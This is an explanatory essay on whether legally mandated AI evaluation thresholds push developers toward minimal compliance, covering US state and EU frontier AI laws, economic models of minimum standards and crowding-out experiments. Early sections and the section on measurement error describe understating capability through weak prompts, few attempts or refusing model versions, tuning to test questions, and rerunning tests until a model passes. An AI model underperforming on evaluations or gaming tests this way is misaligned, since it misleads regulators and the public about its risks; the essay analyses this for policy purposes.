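# Whether Mandated Evaluation Thresholds Lead AI Developers to Minimal Compliance

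## Thresholds in AI law and the ways firms respond to them

A mandatory evaluation threshold is a legal rule that allows a company to release an AI model only if the model achieves a specified result on a test. A common objection is that developers would do just enough to meet the threshold, including those that now do more. This objection raises a question about AI companies in particular, as well as a much older one about how firms behave once a law sets a minimum standard.

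Ice cream makers respond to a legal minimum in different ways. In the United States, they can sell a plain frozen dessert as ice cream only if it is at least 10 percent milkfat. Milkfat is expensive, so economy brands tend to contain about 10 percent. Premium brands often contain 14 percent or more because their customers will pay for it. Some makers have dropped below the minimum and label their products "frozen dairy dessert" instead. Shoppers cannot tell from the name "ice cream" alone whether a product just meets the minimum or far exceeds it.

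The 10 percent figure is a *pass mark*, a score or level that a product must reach on a test before a firm may sell or release it (here, under a particular name). AI law mostly uses other kinds of threshold. A *scope threshold* determines who or what a rule covers, for instance by the amount of computing used to train a model or by the developer's revenue. Crossing it brings duties but doesn't prohibit anything. A *self-set threshold* is a level of capability or risk that a developer writes into its own *safety framework*, a published document stating which risks the company tests for, which results trigger action, and what that action is. A law may then require the company to follow its framework.

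Because people call all of these "thresholds", they can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Training a slightly smaller model to stay outside a law's scope is quite different from cutting safeguards back to the legal minimum.

### What an AI evaluation measures

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which testers give a model a set of tasks, record what it does and score the results. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in real software or guide a novice through growing a pathogen. Others measure safeguards, including how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how much effort it takes to get around a refusal. Testers also examine conduct, such as whether a model deceives its overseers when it has the chance.

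Unlike with milkfat, where more is better, a high score on a dangerous-capability test is bad news, and under most safety frameworks it triggers extra work. A developer therefore gains from a low score, which is easy to produce. Weak prompts, too few attempts, or a version of the model that refuses many questions will make a model look less capable than it is. Failure on a capability test is therefore much weaker evidence about what a model can do than success is.

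The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has provisions aimed at this problem. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, lists what evaluators should have under the Code, including enough staff and computing power and adequate access to the model, which may include its written reasoning and versions with few guardrails. The recommended minimum is twenty business days of access before release. These provisions do not remove the other difficulty, which is that tests measure risk indirectly. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so testers measure a related ability, and a developer can improve its results on that test without reducing the actual risk.

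### Four ways to respond to a line

Suppose five developers score 40, 50, 70, 80 and 90 on a safety test where higher is better, and a new law sets a pass mark of 60. The two weakest might improve to 60 and stop, while the others stay the same. This is *rising only to the bar*, and it raises the average score from 66 to 72. Or the three strongest might also cut back to 60, because neither the law nor their customers reward a higher score. This is *sinking to the bar*, and it lowers the average from 66 to 60.

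*Minimal compliance* means doing what a rule requires and no more. Most of the worry about it concerns firms that would have done more without the rule. A weak firm that improves only enough to meet the requirement has still done what lawmakers wanted, even if they hoped for more.

The developer scoring 50 might also avoid the test by changing its product, size or market so that the rule no longer applies, which is *staying outside the category*. Or it might tune its model to the test's questions until the model scores 60 without being any safer, which is *passing the test without the quality*. Readers can't distinguish this from a real improvement by the published score alone.

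A *notch* is a point where a small change in a product suddenly changes its legal treatment, tax or label. Economists usually start by looking for *bunching*, which means that more products sit just on the favourable side of a notch than a smooth distribution would predict. Bunching is good evidence that firms noticed the notch, but poor evidence of how they responded. If products cluster at a minimum score of 60, the firms could have improved their products to reach it, let better products get worse until they only just met it, gamed the test, or done a mix of these. To tell these apart, researchers need to know where the firms stood before the rule, or to compare them with similar firms that never faced it. Preferably, they would also have a second measure of quality that the firms were not aiming at.

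*Overcompliance* is quality or safety beyond what a rule requires. If the legal minimum is 60, developers already at 70, 80 and 90 overcomply from the first day of the law. Whether they sink toward 60, as predicted, depends on why they were above it. A developer kept at 90 by customers, insurers or its staff's convictions has no new reason to drop. A developer that went to 90 because nobody could say what was enough does have a reason, since the law now sets 60 as sufficient.

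A *coarse label* shows only a class or a pass, not the underlying score, so 60 and 90 look the same to a buyer. *Dropping a label* can mean changing a product so that an unwanted label no longer applies, as when a food company cuts sugar to get rid of a warning. It can also mean giving up a wanted label because its standard has become too costly to meet, as the makers of frozen dairy desserts did. Getting rid of a warning usually involves some real change to the product, though perhaps a small one, whereas giving up a wanted label lets the firm make the product worse.

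### What the laws require in December 2026

No law in force in the United States or the European Union sets a common score that a frontier model must reach before release. The laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use scope thresholds to determine which companies they cover. They then require disclosure and hold each company to thresholds it sets for itself. Because these developers face no common pass mark, researchers can't yet observe whether they bunch at one. China sets pass marks for some AI services, but most of the evidence on how firms respond to pass marks has to come from other industries.

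Three states have such laws. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described them as sharing one core template, with California's SB 53 as the first. The terms below come from the text of SB 53 in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's fine and the European scope threshold and deadlines come from Kodama and Chen, and the European fine comes from Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

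| Law | In force | Scope threshold | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | From January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
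| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Model trained with 10^25 operations or more, or named by the regulator | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

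In California, the count of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the revenue threshold. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold, must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The penalty clause also names only large frontier developers.

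A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company goes about "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" for dangerous capabilities. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But these numbers only determine which risks the framework covers. The developer chooses the test, the score that counts as too high and the response to that score. It can change these choices later if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

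Once a developer publishes its framework, though, it can be fined for breaking it. A company that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. This could lead to minimal compliance even without a pass mark, because developers set their own standards and can lower them.

An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes this as a strength, partly because the field still has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior. The lack of standards is a fair reason not to fix a pass mark now, but it also means that two companies can both report a model below their "high risk" level and mean different things by it.

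According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. It must consider, among other factors, whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will cover them. This certainty is fair to developers, but it also makes the thresholds easier to plan around. It does not show whether any developer has trained a model to stay below them.

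New York's RAISE Act came closer than the other laws to barring the release of a model. The first version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, banned deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm," as quoted by Mondaq. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed a replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended text no longer includes the ban.

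The remaining text is largely California's law with somewhat firmer drafting. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements. One clause still bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and contains no test results.

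**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It has the same developer-set thresholds and a similar filing requirement, and it adds a yearly outside audit. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

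The auditor has to state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework section, describe any material deviations and assess internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the developer's thresholds are adequate, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could get a clean report. The audit should be more useful against a company that announces tests and then skips them.

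In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that developers do not need an audit to do business in the state. Later that month, Newsom ordered a group of experts to propose stronger rules within two months. One proposal before them, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), would have safety frameworks and risk assessments verified under standards that an independent organization deems adequate. If adopted, it could set a common bar for developers, depending on how specific those standards are.

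The European Union's scope threshold is a tenth of the American one, and staying below it is less sure to keep a model out of scope, because the European AI Office, which regulates these models, can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. The office can also excuse a larger one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four duties for covered developers: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents, and keep it secure. These are in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

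The Act states the four duties broadly and leaves the details to the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, among others, signed its safety chapter. Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance and can expect more requests for information. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators for new models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Each developer again sets its own tiers of acceptable risk.

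Europe differs more in what the regulator can do. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists powers to demand documents, run evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, and Stan adds the power to restrict a model's access to the market. If the AI Office began to restrict models based on its own tests, developers would face something like a pass mark, even if the required score were unpublished. The office began more modestly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026. Some concerned safety, security and external evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

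Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute as of December 2, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). A June 2026 executive order created a framework for giving the government access to models before release, but CSIS notes that participation is voluntary. The pending FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the subjects that make up most of the three state laws. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants a version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

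## What economic models predict about minimum standards

Economists model a minimum standard by comparing what a firm earns from quality with what quality costs it, then working out how the firm would respond to the rule. In most of these models, firms below the standard either rise to meet it or leave the market. The results for firms already above the standard vary, mainly because economists make different assumptions about what rewarded those firms for exceeding it and whether the rule changes that reward.

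### A firm facing a notch

As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm of type *a* earns *aq* − *q*²/2 from a product of quality *q*. Buyers pay *aq* for the product, and the quality costs the firm *q*²/2, which rises faster as quality increases. The firm earns most at *q* = *a*, where a small increase in quality would cost as much as it brings in. A firm's type is therefore also the quality it would choose without any rule. A type 16 firm would choose higher quality than a type 8 firm, perhaps because its customers are more demanding.

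Now a regulator offers a benefit worth 8, such as a tax break, for any product with quality of at least 10. A firm of type *a* that raises its quality to 10 gives up (10 − *a*)²/2 in ordinary profit. Type 8 would give up only 2, so it moves to 10. Type 4 would give up 18, so it stays at 4. Type 6 would give up exactly 8, so it is indifferent. Firms from 6 to 10 therefore end up at 10. Firms above 10 collect the benefit without changing anything and have no reason to cut quality, because they would lose more in sales than they saved in costs.

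A pass mark is harsher because a firm that misses it cannot sell at all. At a quality of 10, a firm earns 10*a* − 50, so it makes a profit only if its type *a* is above 5. Firms of types 5 to 10 raise their quality to 10, and those below 5 leave the market. Firms above 10 again do not change their quality.

The bar alone, then, does not make strong firms lower their quality. They do so only if something reduces what they earn from quality above the bar. Suppose the regulator's approval comes with a coarse label, and buyers who used to compare products closely now just look for the label. Quality above 10 then earns half as much as before. A firm of type 16 gets 8 for each unit beyond 10, but even the first of those units costs it more than 10, so it lowers its quality from 16 to 10. If there were no bar and its reward had halved at every level of quality, it would have chosen 8, so the bar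 also stops it from falling further.

| Type (quality with no rule) | Benefit of 8 for reaching 10 | No sales allowed below 10 | Benefit of 8, with a label that halves the reward above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Leaves the market | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 |

Type 24 also drops, but only to 12, because half of its large reward still justifies exceeding the bar. Only types 10 to 20 drop all the way to the bar.

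Products bunch at 10 whether weak firms rise to the bar or strong firms sink to it. Rising firms leave a gap just below the bar, between 6 and 10 in this example, while sinking firms leave one above it, so the gap's position can help researchers tell which happened.

If buyers could never see quality above 10, the type 16 firm exceeded 10 for some reason other than a reward from buyers, and the label gives it no new reason to lower its quality. The example also assumes that each firm's type is fixed. If a legal minimum made managers and staff care less about exceeding it, an effect known as motivational crowding-out, the type itself would fall.

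### Compliance as a defence in court

Fear of lawsuits can also keep a firm above the legal minimum. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models firms that spend money on care to make accidents less likely. The harm an accident would do varies from firm to firm. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the overall distribution and has to set one standard for everyone. Under regulation alone, every firm spends exactly what the standard requires. When firms also face liability, each spends the higher of the standard and the amount that the threat of a lawsuit would make it spend anyway.

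In Shavell's example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. A regulator relying on the standard alone should require $86.12 of care. If victims also sue 90 percent of the time and firms have $80,000 in assets, the best standard is only $70. Firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm then spend only the required $70, while the rest spend more, up to nearly $89 for the most dangerous firms according to the formulas behind the example.

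Suppose lawmakers then made compliance a complete defence against lawsuits. Every firm would drop to the $70 minimum, because meeting it would protect the firm in court and any further care would save it nothing. Accidents at the most dangerous firms would become six to seven times as likely.

Shavell notes that meeting a regulation does not generally protect a firm from liability, though there are exceptions that can be hard to predict. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many injury claims under state law, then declined in 2009 to give approval of a drug's label the same effect. A pass mark for AI models could lead careful developers to lower their standards if lawmakers or courts let developers who met it use a similar defence.

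How far a compliance defence would reduce developers' precautions depends on how much liability was motivating them before. When firms in Shavell's model have only $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, the best standard goes back up to $86.12, and every firm spends exactly that because lawsuits alone would not make any of them spend as much. Liability is weakest where the harm could exceed a firm's assets or where victims can't trace it to its source. Some of the catastrophes that the American AI laws cover could meet both conditions. If liability now gives developers little reason to prevent the worst accidents, a compliance defence removes little incentive, and something other than liability must be keeping careful developers above the minimum.

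Shavell also considers the case where the regulator understands a danger better than firms do. A standard is more useful in that case, because firms that underestimate a risk will spend too little on preventing it, even when they expect to pay for the harm. AI developers usually know more about their own models than the regulator does, which favours liability in Shavell's model, at least for harms that a developer could afford to pay for.

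### Pass-or-fail certificates

Coarse labels can be useful, even though the one in the notch example made strong firms worse. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) ask why certifiers that measure quality precisely often report only that a firm passed. They answer that certification is usually voluntary and takes firms time and trouble. A mediocre firm that won't apply for a certificate showing how mediocre it is may apply for one that puts it in the same class as the best firms.

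Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and applying for a certificate costs 0.4 on the same scale. If the certificate reports exact quality, a firm of quality *x* that applies nets *x* − 0.4. If every firm below it stays out, buyers value uncertified firms at their average, *x*/2. Applying is therefore worthwhile only for firms above 0.8, and buyers can't tell the other four-fifths apart. If the certificate instead shows only that a firm met a pass mark of 0.5, buyers value firms that pass at 0.75 and the rest at 0.25. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.4, so every firm that can pass applies.

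The pass/fail label gives buyers less information about each certified firm but covers many more firms. In this example, the average squared error in buyers' estimates is about 0.021 with the pass/fail label, compared with 0.043 under exact grading. When the cost of applying is low, exact grading is better because most firms apply anyway. The two are equally informative at a cost of about 0.315.

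Harbaugh and Rasmusen find that a mixed scheme, which they call honors grading, does better still in this example. Firms between 0.4 and 0.8 receive a plain pass and firms above 0.8 receive their exact score, which reduces the error to about 0.011. Quality is fixed in their model, so it can't show whether firms would lower it. But by the logic of the notch example, publishing exact scores at the top should also help keep strong firms from lowering their quality, because buyers can again see the quality they are paying for.

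The case for coarse grades depends on testing being voluntary. When a test is mandatory, the regulator doesn't have to persuade firms to take it and can publish their scores. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at environmental labels in OECD countries and found exact or fine grades on only 5 of 174 voluntary labels, but on all 5 mandatory ones. They caution that governments may be more likely to mandate a label where quality is easy to measure. Under this theory, legislators who made AI evaluations compulsory would have little reason to publish only whether a developer passed.

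### Competition between a better firm and a worse one

The firms in these examples ignore their rivals. Early models of minimum standards also left out strategic competition. In Hayne Leland's 1979 model, for instance, firms take market prices as given. According to *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability* (Chen and Serfes, 2011), the conventional view at the time was that a standard would raise the price of the cheapest product and drive some buyers out of the market.

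*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) reached a more favourable result by letting firms compete in both quality and price. Two firms with similar products have to undercut each other, so a gap in quality helps both keep prices up. A standard narrows this gap by forcing the lower-quality firm to improve. The higher-quality firm then raises its own quality to widen the gap again, even though it already met the standard. The gap remains smaller than before, so prices fall relative to quality and every buyer gains.

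In Ronnen's model, higher quality raises a firm's fixed costs, such as research, but not the cost of each unit sold. In *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995), higher quality raises the unit cost instead. The higher-quality firm still improves its product, but fewer buyers may benefit. *Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion* (Ecchia and Lambertini, 1995) summarizes the result: all buyers gain if the standard narrows the quality gap between the firms enough, and otherwise only the lower-quality firm's customers gain.

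Ecchia and Lambertini also fully solve a model of this type. When the regulator sets the standard that is best for society, the better firm raises its quality by exactly a third as much as the weaker firm does. But the better firm's share of customers falls from half to about 36 percent, and its profit before fixed costs falls by almost two-thirds, while the weaker firm earns more than before. A leading AI developer in such a market would have good reason to oppose a threshold that it could easily meet.

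The type of cost doesn't determine whether a minimum standard leads stronger firms to raise or lower their quality. Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, assumes fixed costs, as Ronnen does, but finds that the better firm lowers its quality. The results differ because the models assume different buyers. In the models where the better firm raises its quality, some buyers will pay more for quality than others, so a quality gap lets each firm serve a different group. Garella's buyers all value quality equally but prefer different brands, so a quality gap doesn't separate them into groups, and brand preferences support prices even when the products are equally good.

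In Garella's model, the higher-quality firm improves its product to win customers, and it earns from each improvement in proportion to the number of customers it has. When a standard raises the quality of the rival's product, the higher-quality firm loses some customers. Further improvements then earn it less, so it cuts back on quality.

The better firm's cut in quality can outweigh the weaker firm's improvement. Suppose brand preferences are fairly weak (*t* = 0.25 in Garella's formulas) and quality costs the weaker firm twice as much. With no standard, the better firm chooses a quality of about 0.56 and the weaker firm about 0.06. A standard of 0.15 raises the weaker firm to 0.15 and lowers the better one to 0.48. Average quality, weighted by sales, falls from 0.47 to 0.39. The better firm remains far above the standard, so a regulator looking for firms bunched at the standard would find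 only the weaker one and could miss the decline.

Even a standard that both firms already exceed can matter if buyers are unsure about quality. Garella considers a new company whose quality buyers can judge only roughly. With the standard in place, buyers know the newcomer's product can't be worse than a certain level, so they think more highly of it. The established firm loses some of its advantage and lowers its quality, while the newcomer raises its own. In another example, where two firms are similar and buyers are unsure about both, such a standard can raise the quality of both. Garella describes these results as rather special, but they suggest that a pass mark set below current practice could still change what leading AI developers do, by making lesser-known rivals look safer.

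The effect of a standard also depends on how many firms there are and how they compete. Chen and Serfes note that in Carlo Scarpa's three-firm model (1998), a standard can lower the highest quality on the market. If firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, they rely less on a quality gap to protect their profits. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) shows that the higher-quality firm then improves by no more than about 5.5 percent of the lower-quality firm's improvement. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) finds that a mild standard lowers total welfare in such markets.

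Napel and Oldehaver point out that a model in which firms choose quantities can also represent firms that choose capacity first and compete on price later. This may be the closer match for AI companies, which need to secure computing power before they can sell access to a model. If so, a mandated threshold would give the leading developers only a weak incentive to improve.

The upward push in Ronnen's model also depends on customers who can recognize a safer product and will pay more for it. *Toward a theoretical model of voluntary overcompliance* (Arora and Gangopadhyay, 1995) also attributes quality beyond the legal minimum to such customers. A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier might be this kind of customer. Someone who uses whichever chatbot came with their phone is closer to Garella's buyers, or may not consider safety at all.

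Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, likewise find that a standard leads both the higher-quality and the lower-quality firm to improve. But they also consider a leading firm that influences the standard by committing to a quality level before the regulator acts. This may matter in AI because regulators have few measures of good practice other than what the leading companies already do. A company that expects its current practice to become the legal minimum has to consider what that minimum will cost it and its rivals.

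### When the regulator measures with error

In the models so far, the regulator measures quality perfectly. Chen and Serfes instead assume that the regulator measures quality with random error and fines a firm in proportion to how far its measured quality falls below the standard. A small improvement in quality then reduces the firm's expected fine, per unit of improvement, by the fine per unit of shortfall times the firm's chance of failing the inspection.

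A firm just above the standard could still fail through bad luck, so it has a reason to keep a safety margin. A firm far below the standard will almost certainly fail, but it may find paying the fine cheaper than meeting the standard. When the regulator raises the standard, the firms closest to it have the most to gain from improving. If the weaker firm is far behind, the better firm may improve more. The gap between them then widens, prices rise relative to quality, and some buyers drop out.

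AI evaluations are noisy too, so a developer facing a pass mark would probably aim somewhat above it. Researchers should therefore expect scores to bunch over a range above the mark. If the penalty is a fine that grows with the shortfall, a weak developer can stay below the standard and pay, which an enforced ban on release would not allow.

Chen and Serfes treat the error as random and outside firms' control. A developer that can choose the prompts or repeat the test until its model passes has less need to build in a margin above the standard, so the model could pass without having the quality the test is meant to measure.

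### AI developers and the companies that build on them

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models AI regulation directly, with two companies. The generalist develops a general-purpose AI model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

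The regulator first announces the minimums, and the companies then agree on how to split future revenue. Next, the generalist builds its model to some level of safety, and the specialist decides whether to make it safer before selling it. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the final product. The generalist's model has safety β₀, the final product has safety β₁, and the generalist receives a share δ of the revenue. With the revenue and cost factors set to 1, the generalist earns δβ₁ − β₀² and the specialist earns (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². Each company pays for its own safety work, which costs the square of the improvement it makes.

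With an even split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the final product's safety reaches 0.5. Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, slightly below the product's current level. The generalist can then skip safety work entirely, because the law forces the specialist to do it. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the deal. Final safety falls to 0.49, and the generalist earns more than before.

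A drop of 0.01 is small, but a lower minimum can reduce safety further. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces final safety to exactly that minimum. If the minimum is below 0.375, the generalist would lose more revenue from a less safe product than it would save on safety work, so it behaves as it did without a minimum.

| Minimum safety levels, with revenue split evenly | Safety of the generalist's model | Safety of the final product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
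|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The even split keeps the arithmetic simple, but Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies some revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist lowers final safety. When the generalist takes a larger share, a wider range of minimums is harmful and the harm is greater. In these cases, the final product's safety falls to the minimum because the generalist, which the rule doesn't cover, cuts its own safety work.

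The last row of the table shows what can happen when the regulator covers both companies. Final safety doubles, and both companies earn more. Without regulation, each pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. They would be better off if both promised to do more, but the specialist moves last and would profit from breaking its promise, and regulation prevents this by making the promises binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

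A fuller version of the model adds performance as a second quality that buyers reward. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 cases by computer and again found that weak minimums can lower safety when they fall mainly on the specialist. In an example with three specialists, a minimum of 1.2 for the specialists alone makes products less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the generalist prevents this without reducing performance.

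Laufer and colleagues report that well-chosen minimums for both companies can raise performance as well as safety. In their model, if safety work makes performance cheaper, perhaps because a more reliable model is also more useful, both companies exceed the required safety level. If safety work makes performance more expensive, they have less and less reason to invest in performance.

Some of these assumptions fit the AI industry well. Many companies build products on models they did not develop, and both they and the original developers do safety work. But in the economic model, the harmful case is a weak rule that covers only the specialist. Such a rule is more like the rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, than the American laws for frontier developers, which put duties on the companies that train the AI models.

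The model's link between safety and revenue fits frontier AI less well. In the simplest version of the model, every improvement in safety raises revenue, so even unregulated companies invest in it. That may be realistic for a tool whose mistakes annoy or injure its own users. But frontier laws are mainly concerned with disasters whose victims would mostly be outsiders, and customers have less reason to pay extra to prevent those. Developers would then do less safety work without regulation than the model implies, so a weak minimum standard would have less voluntary work to undermine.

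In the economic model, the specialist can also make up for anything the generalist leaves undone and can never make the product less safe. In practice, a company building a medical chatbot can add checks on the chatbot's advice, but it can't stop other people from using the underlying AI model to design a pathogen. Further training can also weaken the original developer's safeguards.

The model has only one generalist, so it leaves out the competition between developers that determines the outcome in Ronnen's and Garella's models. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety accurately, so developers in the model can't game the test. Many frontier developers also sell their own finished products, such as chatbots and coding tools. For those products, the generalist and the specialist are the same company, which can't save money by leaving the safety work to someone else.

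## Experiments on imposed minimums

Most economic models of minimum standards leave out motivational crowding-out, the loss of people's own drive to exceed a minimum. Researchers can test for it by imposing a minimum on only some people, then checking whether those who would have exceeded it do less.

### A minimum as a sign of distrust

The best-known experiment of this kind is Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, holds 120 units of experimental money and decides how many to pass to another player, the principal. Each unit passed is worth two to the principal. A selfish agent would pass nothing, while passing 40 would leave both players with 80. Before the agent decides, the principal can leave the choice open or require a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version of the experiment.

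Falk and Kosfeld found that most agents passed on less when the principal imposed a minimum. If agents' goodwill were fixed, the minimum would have raised the lowest transfers and left the rest alone. *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) reports that with a minimum of 10, the average transfer fell from 23 units to 17.5, so the average principal who imposed it received 35 units instead of 46. Most of the agents who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

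The average combines two opposite effects. Suppose four agents would freely give 0, 10, 30 and 40 units, an average of 20. A minimum of 10 lifts the first agent to 10, which raises the average to 22.5. If the most generous agent takes offence and drops from 40 to 32, the average is 20.5, so the principal gains a little. If that agent drops to 10, the average is 15 and the principal loses. Economists call the generous agent's cutback a *hidden cost of control*, and it can exist even when the minimum helps the principal overall.

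Later experiments usually found the hidden cost but not the overall loss. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with several groups of subjects, and the minimum made principals slightly worse off in some groups and better off in others. Hagemann (2007) had earlier found no statistically significant effect, but Kessler and Leider point out that the study had only 30 agents in each treatment. Its average difference of 5.3 units was almost the same as the 5.5 that Falk and Kosfeld originally measured with 72 agents, so Hagemann's result is weak evidence against theirs.

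The replications support a narrower claim than the original paper's title might suggest. Some people who would have exceeded a minimum give less when someone imposes it on them. Whether they cut their giving by more than the least generous people raise theirs depends on who is playing and how the minimum comes about.

### Who imposes the minimum, and on whom

In Falk and Kosfeld's game, the principal restricts one particular person, and only the principal benefits. Kessler and Leider tested whether agents resented the restriction because it was one-sided. They had 464 students play a similar game for 20 rounds, with a randomly chosen, anonymous partner each time and a minimum of only 4 units. Before each round, the two players could make a non-binding agreement that whoever became the agent would pass on 40. Most pairs did, which raised voluntary transfers and so gave agents more room to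 reduce them.

The researchers then varied how the minimum was imposed. In the one-sided version, the principal decided whether to restrict the agent. In the shared version, one player decided before a random draw assigned the roles, so the minimum would bind whichever of them became the agent. In the consent version, the minimum applied only if both players had asked for it before the draw. The averages below are for pairs that had agreed on 40.

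| How the minimum came about | Average transfer when the other player did not want a minimum | Average transfer when the other player wanted one |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 29.28 | 23.62 |
| Shared | 27.27 | 24.95 |
| By consent | 19.78 | 22.22 |

The minimum clearly lowered the average amount passed on only in the one-sided version, where far fewer agents passed on the promised 40 and many more passed on exactly the minimum of 4. In the shared version, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. In the consent version, the average rose, mainly because agents who would have given nothing gave 4, and there was no sign that generous agents gave less.

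Kessler and Leider also ran a one-sided version in which a player could restrict only the other player, before either knew who would be the agent. Agents behaved almost exactly as they did when they knew their roles from the start, so timing does not explain the difference.

Kessler and Leider conclude that people accept a minimum more readily when the procedure is fair. Average transfers were similar in all three versions when the other player wanted a minimum (about 22 to 25 units), but varied much more when the other player didn't want one (about 20 to 29). Much of the apparent harm in the one-sided version may therefore have been the loss of extra units that agents gave to principals who could have restricted them but chose not to. The comparison is rough because players chose whether to make the agreement, and different students played the shared and consent versions.

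This matters for AI because a government may have no pass mark because it lacks the votes or expertise to set one, rather than because it trusts developers. Developers who don't see this as a favour have less reason to cut back their voluntary efforts when lawmakers introduce a pass mark.

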